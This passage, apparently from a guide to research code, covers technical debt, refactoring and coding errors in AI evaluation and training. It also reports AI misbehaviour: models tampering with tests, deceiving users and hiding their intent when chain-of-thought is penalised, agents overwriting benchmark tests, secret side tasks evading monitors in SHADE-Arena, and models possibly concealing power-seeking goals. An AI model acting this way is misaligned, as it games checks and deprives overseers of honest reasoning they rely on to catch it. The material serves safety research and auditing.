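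Of the 370 comments in Bhatia and colleagues' sample, 111 were in code that builds models, 92 in data preprocessing and only 15 in model validation. The low count is weak evidence that validation code is in good condition, since projects may contain less of it or developers may examine it less closely.

### How long debt stays

By January 2021, developers had removed 27% (18,319) of the debt comments that O'Brien and colleagues collected. The true share is probably higher, because the method counted a comment as still present if someone had reworded it before deleting it. *An Exploratory Study on the Introduction and Removal of Different Types* (2021) cites two earlier studies of conventional software, in which developers removed about 57% and 74% of debt comments.

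The second of those studies covered five open-source projects, and later papers report its timings differently. *An Exploratory Study* reports that debt remained for an average of 82 to 613 days, whereas *FIXME* (2022) gives those figures as medians and 18 to 173 days as the averages. The shorter times are more likely to be the medians, because a few very old comments raise an average more than a median.

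Bhatia and colleagues estimate that developers remove comments admitting technical debt 3.7 times faster in machine learning projects than in others. The developers may not be repairing the debt faster, because a comment also disappears when someone deletes the whole file, as researchers often do with failed experiments. The debt that lasts longest tends to come from large changes that span many simple files, so the days after such a change are a good time to look for shortcuts.

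Repair effort also varies with the type of debt. O'Brien and colleagues found that developers changed more code when they removed comments about poorly separated components than when they removed comments about data handling or settings. They also removed the comments about components sooner, perhaps because those problems got in the way of other work. In *technical debt*, Khatchadourian summarises a 2021 study with Tang and colleagues that found model code was among the most refactored code in machine learning systems.

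None of these studies measured how many hours the debt cost. Researchers therefore have to estimate that for their own projects.

### A break-even rule

Refactoring saves time overall if

h × n × q > c

where h is the number of hours it saves per experiment, n is the number of further experiments if the project continues, q is the chance that it continues, and c is the number of hours the refactoring takes. Suppose a cleaner script would save 1.5 hours per experiment, the researcher plans 40 more experiments, and the project has a 50% chance of continuing. The expected saving is 1.5 × 40 × 0.5 = 30 hours, so the researcher should spend at most 30 hours on refactoring.

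The researcher should apply the rule to each part of the work separately. Suppose reorganising the grader takes 5 hours and saves 1 hour per experiment, while reorganising the plotting code takes 20 hours and saves half an hour per experiment. Doing both takes 25 hours, which is under the limit of 30, and gains 5 hours on average. Reorganising only the grader gains 15 hours on average, because it avoids spending 20 hours on the plotting code to save 10.

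Waiting to refactor can also be worthwhile. Suppose the whole refactoring takes 20 hours and saves 1.5 hours per experiment. The first four of 40 planned experiments will show whether the project should continue, and there is a 50% chance that it will. Refactoring now saves 6 hours on the first four experiments and an average of 27 on the rest, for an average net gain of 13 hours. Waiting for the four results gives a 50% chance of spending 20 hours to save 54, for an average net gain of 17 hours. This supports Hughes and Perez's practice of moving code out of notebooks once an idea looks feasible.

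The least certain input is usually h. A researcher can estimate it better by recording for a week how long they spend finding the right settings file or making the same edit in several places. The rule also leaves out mistakes. A 5% chance that refactoring introduces an error that wastes 100 hours adds an expected 5 hours to c.

Four events are good reasons to redo the calculation:

- A second person starts to use the code. This may double n, and the new user will also need time to learn what every switch does.
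- Someone is about to make a third copy of the same code. Two copies may turn out to need different changes, but a third suggests that people will keep copying it.
- The project moves from cheap trials to expensive runs. A wrong setting that used to waste ten minutes may now waste several days of computing.
- Someone finds the same bug twice. If the apostrophe bug is fixed in one grader and then turns up in another, the project needs one shared grader.

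Untidy code alone isn't a good reason, because n may be zero.

### Refactoring without changing the results

A researcher should first mark the version of the code that produced the published numbers, then save its outputs. A few commands are enough for the grader.

```
git tag paper-results                         # keep the published version
python grade.py replies.jsonl > before.csv    # freeze the labels
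# make one small change to the code
python grade.py replies.jsonl > after.csv
diff before.csv after.csv                     # prints nothing if all labels match
git commit -am "Move refusal phrases into one list"
```

Both runs grade the same saved replies, and `before.csv` serves as the golden output.

Small steps make a mismatch easy to trace. If 30 labels change after one edit, the cause is in that edit, but after 12 edits the researcher has to search all of them. Someone who notices a bug along the way should finish the current step, commit it, and fix the bug separately. Otherwise, the changes they expect from the fix could hide a mistake in the refactoring.

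The saved outputs can reveal changes only under the settings that produced them. If the researcher saves labels from the default settings and then deletes the `old_parser` switch, every label will match, even if a figure in the paper's appendix depended on that switch. The researcher should therefore save one output for each combination of settings used to produce a published number.

Other people's code may depend on the files too. Sculley and colleagues warn of undeclared consumers, systems that use a model's output without the model's owners knowing. In a research group, an undeclared consumer could be a colleague's notebook that reads the third column of the label file. Asking the group before changing the file's format takes less time than working out later why a plot is wrong.

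The tagged version remains useful after the refactoring. If a reader asks why the current script gives 40% when the paper reports 25%, the researcher can run both versions on the saved replies and find the labels that differ. The tag preserves only the code, so the researcher should keep the saved replies and the library versions with it.

### How coding agents change the cost

In 2026, coding agents translated Bun, a large set of tools for running and building JavaScript software, from the programming language Zig to Rust in less than two weeks. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) discloses that Anthropic had bought Bun and employed him, and that he used a pre-release version of its model Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. He therefore had an interest in the translation's success, although he also knew the code better than any outsider.

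The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that Sumner divided the work among four copies of the repository, with 16 agents working in each. Over about two days, the agents rewrote 535,496 lines of Zig in Rust, and two adversarial AI reviews checked each commit. None of the new code compiled at first, and the agents needed about 12 more hours to fix the compiler errors.

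Bun's existing tests were essential to the port. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) points out that Bun's developers had written them in TypeScript, so the same tests could check both the Zig and the Rust versions. If the tests had been in Zig, the agents would have had to translate them too, and might have made the same mistake in the tests and the program. Sumner didn't expect the port to work, but he decided to merge it after a high share of the tests began to pass and he saw how closely the Rust code matched the original.

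Sumner still spent most of 11 days monitoring the agents, reading their output for problems and changing their instructions. He couldn't have read all the code carefully, because the change added about a million lines. One person reading 130 lines an hour, roughly the fastest rate for Basili and Selby's professionals, would need nearly four years of full-time work to read them. By 19 July, the Rust version appeared to be running inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on what Willison describes as millions of devices. That is good evidence that the port works in ordinary use, but the tests and early use could both have missed rare faults.

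Research code seldom has these advantages. Most of the deep learning projects that Wang and colleagues studied had no unit tests, and a script with one user won't get the heavy use that exposes bugs. But a researcher can copy the most useful feature of Bun's tests, their independence from the code they check. A test that feeds saved replies to the script and checks the resulting labels will still work after an agent rewrites every function, or even changes the language. A test that calls the script's internal functions may need rewriting too.

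Agents can reduce both the time a researcher spends on refactoring and the time it saves. In the example, each planned experiment adds 0.75 hours to the expected saving, so a 30-hour refactoring needs 40 planned experiments to break even. If an agent does the work and the researcher spends four hours on instructions and checking, six are enough. But an agent can also make the repetitive edits in the old script. If refactoring then saves the researcher only half an hour per experiment, the break-even point rises to 16 planned experiments.

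## Errors in the code that measures AI safety

Published measurements of AI systems have contained faults much like those in the refusal-rate script. Some made a defence look stronger than it was, and others made models look more or less capable than they were.

A coding error here means a mistake that makes a program calculate something its author wouldn't defend, whereas a contestable choice of method is one the author would defend but another researcher might reject. A disputed method can change a published result as much as a coding error can, but fixing the error gives a corrected number.

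### METR's time-horizon correction

METR rates AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, where a task's length is the time a skilled person needs for it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR uses about 230 tasks, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with lengths from one second to more than 20 hours.

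METR fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here σ is the logistic function, p is the chance of success, t is the task's length and h is the 50% horizon. The slope β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, roughly the values for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, the curve predicts success on 82% of one-hour tasks and 50% of 12-hour tasks.

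The program should have chosen the h and β that made the observed results most likely. A note by Alexander Barry of METR explains that it instead maximised

C × L − β²

where L is the log-likelihood, a measure of how well the curve fits the results, and C was 10. The second term penalised steep slopes. Statisticians often use such penalties to stop small data sets from producing extreme slopes, and some software libraries apply one by default. But METR had no good reason to pull its slopes towards zero, and Barry calls the penalty a mistake.

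The program penalized steeper curves, so it fitted one that was slightly too flat. The effect on the 50% horizon depended on where most of the informative tasks lay. Suppose a strong model passes 80% of two-hour tasks, and any curve has to go through that point. With a slope of 1, the curve falls to 50% at 8 hours. With a slope of 0.8, it reaches 50% at 11.3 hours. For a weak model that passes 20% of ten-minute tasks, the same flattening lowers the 50% horizon from 2.5 minutes to 1.8.

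The penalty stayed in the program until 3 March 2026, according to the list of updates in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR then raised C to 100,000, which made the penalty too small to matter. Recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from about 14.5 hours to 12. Earlier models' 50% horizons changed less, but their 80% horizons, which the penalty had generally made too low, changed more.

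A 20% cut equals about four weeks of progress at the 89-day doubling time that METR had estimated in January. The correction therefore matters when comparing two models released a month apart, but it hardly changes the long-term trend.

### A test that would have exposed the penalty

Parameter recovery is a good test for this kind of error. It checks whether an analysis returns the values used to simulate its data. The code below, which is an illustration and not METR's own test, simulates three models with known horizons on the real task lengths.

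```python
rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
for true_h in [5, 60, 720]:                       # weak, middling and strong, in minutes
    p = 1 / (1 + (task_minutes / true_h) ** 0.6)  # chance of success on each task
    fitted = []
    for _ in range(200):
        rate = rng.binomial(8, p) / 8             # 8 attempts at each task
        fitted.append(fit_horizon(task_minutes, rate))
    assert 0.95 < np.median(fitted) / true_h < 1.05
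```

If the penalty inflated the strong model's horizon as much as it inflated Opus 4.6's, the final ratio would be about 1.2 and the test would fail. A researcher who simulated only the middling model might miss the problem, because the penalty had less effect on models in the middle of the range. The simulation therefore needs a model near the edge of the task suite, where METR's newest results lie.

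The test can't show whether METR chose the right curve, because the simulated results follow that curve by design.

### Wider uncertainty from the choice of tasks

The penalty changed the results much less than a different set of tasks could. In January 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729 minutes. Cutting the estimate by 20% gives 256 minutes, well inside that interval. Barry considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty and estimates that it could often change the results by a factor of two in either direction.

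When METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, mostly because of the new tasks and chance variation between runs. METR also changed or removed some old tasks because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring code had errors or models could easily cheat on them. Of the 31 tasks that should take a person at least eight hours, only five had measured human times, and the other lengths were estimates.

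A few tasks can largely determine the result for the strongest models. Without the publicly available tasks, the time horizon of Opus 4.6 falls from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the model did very well on a few public machine learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those tasks. Whether to include the public tasks is debatable, and the choice changes the estimate twice as much as the coding error did.

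The shape of the curve is another such choice. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the logistic curve flattens to fit those failures. Barry changed the data for Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This could only improve its record, yet its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve became steeper. Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. The curve that best predicted results on unseen groups of tasks gave all models the same slope. Pulling slopes towards a shared value can therefore be sensible, although pulling them towards zero wasn't.

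Forecasts are even more sensitive to such choices. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an independent analysis, found that four statistical models fitted METR's data equally well but predicted very different future horizons.

As in the radiotherapy study, the intervals didn't account for the coding error. METR calculates them by repeatedly resampling the tasks and attempts and refitting the curve, so every refit included the penalty while it remained in the code. The error also biased the results for all the strongest models in the same direction. One of the main researchers behind the measurements had already warned, in a January post for METR, that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

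### Sabre and the attack that didn't work

An error in the code that attacks a defence can make the defence look safe. This happened with Sabre, a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model misclassify them. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, accepted the Sabre paper for 2024.

Attackers usually find adversarial examples by following the model's gradient, which shows how to change each part of the input to make a mistake more likely. If the gradient is wrong, the attack fails even when the model is easy to fool. Researchers call this gradient masking. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) found clear signs of it in Sabre's published evaluation.

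The cause was an unnecessary use of BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation) in Sabre's evaluation code. BPDA replaces the gradient of a step in the defence with an approximation, which helps when the step has no usable gradient. Here it made the attack follow a poor approximation instead of the real gradient. Carlini changed the one line that applied BPDA, and Sabre's robust accuracy, the share of inputs it still classified correctly under attack, fell to 0%.

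Sabre's authors responded by changing the defence and adding a component that their paper hadn't described. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* reports a second bug in this version, which Carlini again exposed by modifying one line. After he put the first draft of his paper online, Sabre's authors changed the defence again, and he broke that version too. Even if one of the revised versions had held up, it would have been a different defence from the one the conference's reviewers had accepted.

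Researchers can check for gradient masking by letting the attack change the input without limit. The attack should then succeed every time, because it could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. If it still fails, the attack is broken. Researchers can run this check in minutes, but the bias that neq1 describes makes them less likely to do so when a new defence performs well, especially if they built it themselves.

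### Graders that pass an agent for doing nothing

Benchmarks for AI agents are harder to score than multiple-choice tests because an agent's output may be a block of code, a changed file or a booked flight. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined ten such benchmarks in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. They chose them from 17 that major AI companies used or that had won conference awards, requiring public code, favouring popular ones and covering every type of skill. Seven of the ten had faults in their scoring, and seven had faults in the tasks themselves. Because these benchmarks are prominent, the shares may not hold for a small evaluation that a research group writes for one paper.

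Like the refusal-rate script, the benchmark τ-bench has trouble with empty replies. It tests whether agents can handle customer requests, such as changing an airline booking. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer wants something the rules forbid, so the correct result is an unchanged database. The grader checks only the database, so an agent that returns empty replies scores 38% on the airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. The fault could add at most 38 percentage points to a real agent's score, and less if the agent refuses some of those requests for the right reason.

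In OSWorld, which tests whether agents can operate a computer, the fault lowered scores. Its graders checked for particular elements on live websites, and 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser section broke when the sites changed. Zhu and colleagues report that this underestimated a leading agent's performance by 28 percentage points, which equals the share of broken tasks and is therefore the largest effect they could have had. The graders may have been correct at release, and a unit test written then would have helped only if someone kept rerunning it on the live sites.

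Zhu and colleagues also repaired CVE-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether agents can break into websites through known vulnerabilities. In one kind of attack, the agent tells a database to pause if a guess about its contents is correct, then measures the delay. The grader searched the database log for the command `SLEEP`, so an agent could pass by writing it anywhere in a query, even if the database never paused. This error raised the measured success rate by 32.5 percentage points.

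Agents can also interfere with the grader. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite the files in the archive without the password. An agent that replaced each test with one that always passes would score 100% without completing any jobs. Poor isolation can also cause harm outside a benchmark, and in 2026 misconfigured evaluations let models reach real systems.

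### Tests that reject correct solutions

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 bug-fixing problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives the code and a description of the bug, and its fix counts as correct if it passes tests that the model can't see. The benchmark's creators had three engineers review each problem to remove bad ones, but OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many remained.

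OpenAI didn't draw a random sample. It audited the 138 problems that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each of them. They found serious faults in 59.4%, or about 82 problems. The faults fell into three groups:

- **Tests that demanded a particular implementation (35.5%).** One problem asks for a program to read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentions, so a correct fix with a different function name fails.
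- **Tests of features that the description left out (18.8%).** The original programmers of one fix had dealt with three bugs at once. The benchmark describes only one of them but tests all three.
- **Other faults (5.1%).**

The 59.4% fault rate applies only to the problems that were closely audited. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If all 82 were impossible, the highest fair score would be about 84%. The best published score was 80.9%, so the benchmark had little room left to separate the leading models.

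The answers had also leaked into some models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and all the models OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or exact details of the problem descriptions. The leak raised scores more for models that had memorised more of the fixes, so it doesn't reliably cancel out the effect of the strict tests, which made models look less capable.

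OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of the flagged tasks to be broken, and five engineers per task, in a separate review, judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. The two reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so they would have missed any broken task that the filter did not flag.

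The 30% includes tasks whose tests are too lenient as well as tasks whose tests are too strict. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, so if 30% are broken, at least 10% of the tasks must be both broken and passed. Some of those passes may come from lenient tests that accept an incomplete fix, and others from models that guessed or remembered an unstated requirement. Engineers chose lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, while the review that used agents did so in 4.1%, so the agents may have been worse at noticing undeserved passes.

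Passing tests is also a questionable measure of good work. METR found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written fixes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. A maintainer may reject a working fix because it is hard to read, so the rejected fixes aren't necessarily wrong, but a score based on tests can still exaggerate how useful an agent would be to those projects.

### Errors that make systems look safer or more capable

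| Error | Effect on the measurement | A check that could find it |
|---|---|---|
| METR's slope penalty | Strong models looked more capable, and weak ones less | Recover known horizons from simulated results |
| Sabre's attack code | The defence looked safer | Attack with no limit on changes to the input |
| τ-bench's unchanged database | Agents looked more capable | Run an agent that does nothing |
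| CVE-Bench's search for `SLEEP` | Agents looked better at hacking | Submit a query that contains the command but never runs it |
| OSWorld's outdated graders | Agents looked less capable | Rerun a known correct solution regularly |
| SWE-bench Verified's strict tests | Models looked less capable | Ask an engineer to solve the task from its description alone |

Only the Sabre error directly made a system look safer. But a benchmark that underestimates a dangerous skill can have the same effect, and a company may then release the model with fewer precautions. If a hacking benchmark rejected correct attacks the way SWE-bench Verified rejects correct fixes, models would seem less dangerous than they are. The CVE-Bench fault had the opposite effect and could have led to unnecessary restrictions. These waste time and money but are usually easier to reverse than a harmful release.

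The way researchers choose which results to inspect also affects which errors they find. OpenAI's first audit covered problems that a model often failed, so it was well suited to finding tests that were too strict but likely to miss lenient ones, which produce passes. A researcher checking a new grader should therefore carefully read a random sample of both passes and failures. If 10% of the passes are undeserved, a random sample of 20 passes has an 88% chance of including at least one of them.

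## Errors in training code and what they did to safety claims

An error in training code is harder to undo than one in analysis code because it changes the model. When METR removed the penalty from its curve-fitting program, it could recalculate time horizons from saved results because the penalty had not affected the models it had rated. Fixing training code protects the next training run, but the existing model keeps what it learned until someone trains it again, which may be too expensive for a large model.

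A training error can also make later safety evaluations unreliable. If the error teaches a model to conceal something, even a correct evaluation may miss it, and the developer may wrongly conclude that the model is safe.

### A flipped sign in 2019

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained OpenAI's GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive, happy style. People picked the best of four continuations, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trained GPT-2 to score well. Chasing the score alone would have led to incoherent text, so the researchers subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original model's writing:

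R = r − β log(π/ρ)

Here r is the reward model's score, π and ρ are the probabilities that the trained and original models give to the text, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

A refactor then introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced gibberish, which is easy to notice, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. The description fits a program that negated all of R and then negated the penalty again, leaving −r − β log(π/ρ). The model was therefore trained to produce the text that people would rate worst, while the penalty still kept it close to natural English.

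Ziegler and colleagues' formula for the best possible model shows how complete the reversal was. With the correct sign, that model gives each text a probability proportional to ρe^(r/β), where ρ is the text's probability under GPT-2 and r is its score. Suppose GPT-2 is equally likely to write a cheerful sentence that scores 1 and an offensive one that scores −1, and β is 0.5. Correct training makes the cheerful sentence about 55 times as likely as the offensive one, and flipping the sign reverses that ratio. Gibberish stays rare either way because its ρ is tiny.

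The instructions told the people rating the text to give sexually explicit content very low ratings. The model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after it had finished. They concluded that any rater should have been able to stop the training, as workers at Toyota can stop a production line by pulling the Andon cord.

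A golden-output test would probably have caught the bug before training began, because the reward for every saved text would have changed sign.

An automatic stop could also have worked while everyone slept. In some of their experiments, Ziegler and colleagues had people compare the trained model's continuations with the original model's throughout the run. A program could stop training if the trained model won fewer than 80 of 200 comparisons. If the two models were equally good, this would happen only about 0.2% of the time.

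### Why developers keep the chain of thought out of the reward

Developers use other models to search a model's chain of thought for signs of cheating. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that such monitoring caught models subverting tests in coding tasks and deceiving users. But when OpenAI penalised the "bad thoughts", most of the misbehaviour continued and the models hid their intent.

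Penalising a model for mentioning cheating in its reasoning can train it to hide the cheating. Suppose a model solves a coding task honestly 30% of the time but can always pass by tampering with the tests. It earns 1 point for passing and loses 1 point if its reasoning mentions tampering. Honest work then earns 0.3 points on average, open cheating earns 0 and silent cheating earns 1. Without the penalty, training still rewards cheating, but the model gains nothing by hiding it, so a monitor can find the cheating and the developer can repair the tests.

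A grader can create the same pressure even if it isn't designed to detect misbehaviour. If it is meant to score only the quality of an answer but also receives the reasoning, it may lower the score because of doubts or alarming remarks in the reasoning that the user would never see.

### Anthropic's repeated exposure of reasoning

In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed in its alignment risk update for Claude Mythos Preview that a technical error had given reward code access to the model's chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes (individual attempts at a task). The affected episodes came from operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. In some cases, the code passed the reasoning to preference models, which score replies by how much people would like them.

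The error had already affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic gives the 8% figure only for Mythos Preview, but a later article by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research applies it to all three models.

Anthropic checked its training environments before use and fixed many problems. The company looked for loopholes in the tasks and for prompts that didn't match their rewards, but these checks wouldn't necessarily reveal that a grader was receiving text it shouldn't see.

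Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but considers some effect on its ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets plausible. Two of its tests bear on this:

- Researchers replaced the model's reasoning on maths problems with a paraphrase, and its performance didn't suffer. This is evidence against a hidden code in the wording, but a model can also conceal something by leaving it out.
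- In SHADE-Arena, a model tries to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. When models wrote long chains of thought, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to 3.8% for Mythos Preview.

Neither result isolates the effect of the error. Mythos Preview is more capable than its predecessors, which could explain the rise on SHADE-Arena. Opus 4.6 is a poor baseline because its training had the same error. A cleaner test would compare Mythos Preview with a copy trained without the error.

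Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview rated the risk from misalignment "very low, but higher than for previous models". The error weakens the evidence for that rating but does not overturn the rating. Anthropic's risk update had already warned that reading a model's reasoning is not a reliable way to detect harmful intent in general, and the update also relied on alignment tests, records of internal use and monitoring of training data.

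Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT stands for chain of thought) accepts that Anthropic relied little on the CoT being free of such training, so it doesn't treat the errors as typical of Anthropic's safety work. Its main criticism is that Anthropic should have changed its process after finding an earlier, separate error. That error had exposed reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. The reasoning of an older model, Claude Opus 4, had also reached graders, apparently because Anthropic hadn't clearly decided whether to prevent this.

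Redwood estimates that noticing the larger error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few person-hours, and a process that caught such errors fairly reliably before training a couple of person-weeks. Both figures are guesses by an informed outsider, as Redwood admits to speculating wildly about what happened inside Anthropic.

The process would probably be worthwhile even if Redwood's estimate is several times too low. Suppose a company that has made this mistake once has a 50% chance of repeating it, and the process catches 90% of repeats. Spending two person-weeks, or 80 hours, on the process would then save time on average if a repeat would waste more than about 180 hours. Retraining a leading model, or investigating whether one hides its reasoning, could easily take longer than that.

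### What OpenAI found in its own training runs

Redwood's article also praised OpenAI for apparently keeping reasoning out of the reward. OpenAI later built a system to detect graders with access to the chain of thought, applied it to past training runs and found that the company had made the same kind of mistake.

Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's disclosure of this error, which affected models including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. The faulty grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's episodes, though Redwood couldn't tell whether that meant 1.5% of all the reinforcement learning or of only one part.

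OpenAI concluded that the error probably had no substantial effect on monitorability, which is how reliably a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Redwood mostly agrees but points out gaps in the evidence.

| OpenAI's test | Result | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Compare graders that could see the reasoning with graders that couldn't | No easily measured difference in scores | An effect on about 1% of scores, hidden by ordinary disagreement between graders |
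| Track a monitorability score during the affected training | Fairly constant | A change in rare remarks that the score doesn't capture |
| Train GPT-5.4 Instant again | No effect on the monitorability score | A different result for GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI didn't retrain |
| Deliberately grade reasoning in separate experiments | No change in the properties tested | Faster changes in other properties, such as admitting to bad goals |

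All but one of the separate experiments applied this pressure to more samples than the training of any affected released model did. The experiments are therefore good evidence about the properties OpenAI tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounds.

Redwood describes a case that all four tests could miss. If a model mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader lowered the reward only in those, the model might learn to stop mentioning the goal without losing it. Since 1.5% of all episodes were affected, this would involve 15 episodes in a million. Redwood's review mistakenly gives the figure as 150 in a million.

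The correction weakens the example but doesn't disprove it. Redwood guesses that the training might have covered ten trillion tokens, and 15 in a million of those would still be 150 million tokens. OpenAI hasn't published the actual number, which is commercially sensitive. Nobody knows how little training is enough to suppress such a rare remark.

Redwood estimates a roughly 3% chance that the models learned to hide something of this kind. Even if they did, it expects their reasoning would usually reveal an attempt to do damage. The greater harm would be losing early evidence that a model had bad goals, evidence that could also help explain the behaviour of later models trained on its outputs.

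Redwood thinks OpenAI's evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern that the disclosure would otherwise have caused. That judgement depends on some trust in OpenAI, and Redwood thinks the evidence would not convince a reader who suspects the company of reporting only favourable results. OpenAI did show Redwood a draft and add answers to Redwood's most important questions.

### How many episodes an audit has to read

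Redwood suggests that someone at Anthropic could have read the exact input to the reward function in 100 random episodes. If a fault affects a share f of episodes, the chance that a random sample of n includes at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

For the 8% fault and 100 episodes, this is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or 99.98%.

| Share of episodes affected | Chance that 100 episodes include one | Episodes needed for a 95% chance |
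|---|---|---|
| 8% (Mythos Preview) | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1.5% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) | 78% | 199 |
| 0.01% (upper limit for the earlier Opus 4.6 error) | 1% | About 30,000 |

The calculation assumes that the reader recognises the fault on sight, which requires knowing that the chain of thought shouldn't be there. Redwood Research suspects that Anthropic may not have communicated this clearly. A reader who doesn't know the rule could read all 100 episodes and report nothing wrong, whereas one who knows it but overlooks half of the exposed episodes would still have a 98% chance of catching the 8% fault.

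Choosing more carefully which episodes to check makes rare faults easier to find. Redwood recommends extra checks near the end of training, where episodes may have more influence on the final model. If a fault affected 0.01% of all episodes, and all of those were in the last 1% of training, then 1% of the episodes in that final part would be faulty. A random sample of 100 of them would have a 63% chance of including at least one faulty episode.

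The fault may also affect every episode in a few environments, each with its own tasks and reward code. Reading one episode from each environment would then expose the fault, even if training rarely used the affected environments. An auditor can do this before training starts, when no representative sample of episodes exists.

### Changing only the reasoning

A program can check far more episodes than a person can read. Redwood Research proposes changing only the chain of thought in an episode and checking whether the reward changes. This is an invariance test, because the reward should depend only on the model's actions and answers. The sketch below adds a stricter check that searches the grader's input for a planted word.

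```python
marker = "zebra-4417"
for env in environments:
    ep = run_episode(env)
    edited = ep.with_thoughts(marker + " I will fake the test results.")
    assert marker not in grader_input(edited)           # the grader can't see the reasoning
    assert abs(reward(edited) - reward(ep)) <= noise    # the reward doesn't depend on it
```

The replacement should be something a grader would dislike. A bland sentence might leave the score unchanged even if the grader had read it.

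If the grader is a language model, its scores may vary between runs, so the researcher first has to measure the noise by scoring unchanged episodes repeatedly. If scores on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 1 point, and seeing the reasoning lowers them by 0.1 points on average, the researcher needs about 1,600 pairs of scores for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Searching for the marker takes one episode per environment and has no noise, but it misses reasoning that another program has summarised before passing it on.

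Neither check covers every way training can shape reasoning. Mythos Preview's replies, which graders are supposed to see, sometimes contain text that resembles its private reasoning. Rewarding tidier replies may therefore make the private reasoning tidier too.

Models can also pick up behavior from earlier models. Anthropic starts training each new model partly on transcripts from earlier ones, and models further back in that chain had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A company can therefore fix its reward code and still pass on the effects of the old error. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic's models reveal much less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, and that indirect pressures explain more of this difference than the accidental exposure does. Redwood therefore warns against focusing too much on accidental grading.

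### Changes to training practice in late 2026

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run for a frontier model. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a full, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls that standard an aspiration and its guidelines preliminary.

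Several of the guidelines address these errors. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, automated graders should not have access to a model's step-by-step reasoning, and both people and AI agents should review the training data. A monitoring system should alert someone on call and automatically pause a run before it causes harm. This resembles the cord for stopping training that Ziegler and colleagues wanted in 2019, but it would also work when no one is watching.

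By November, OpenAI had moved from proposals to some new requirements. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. A safety case can still contain a false claim if its authors never test the code behind it. The claim that graders cannot see the reasoning, for instance, would have looked true for every affected model until someone checked.

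Outsiders will now be able to check some of these claims. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, who can receive source code and training data where an evaluation needs them. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether training gave models a reason to subvert their developers, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. Apollo will publish its conclusions, though OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.
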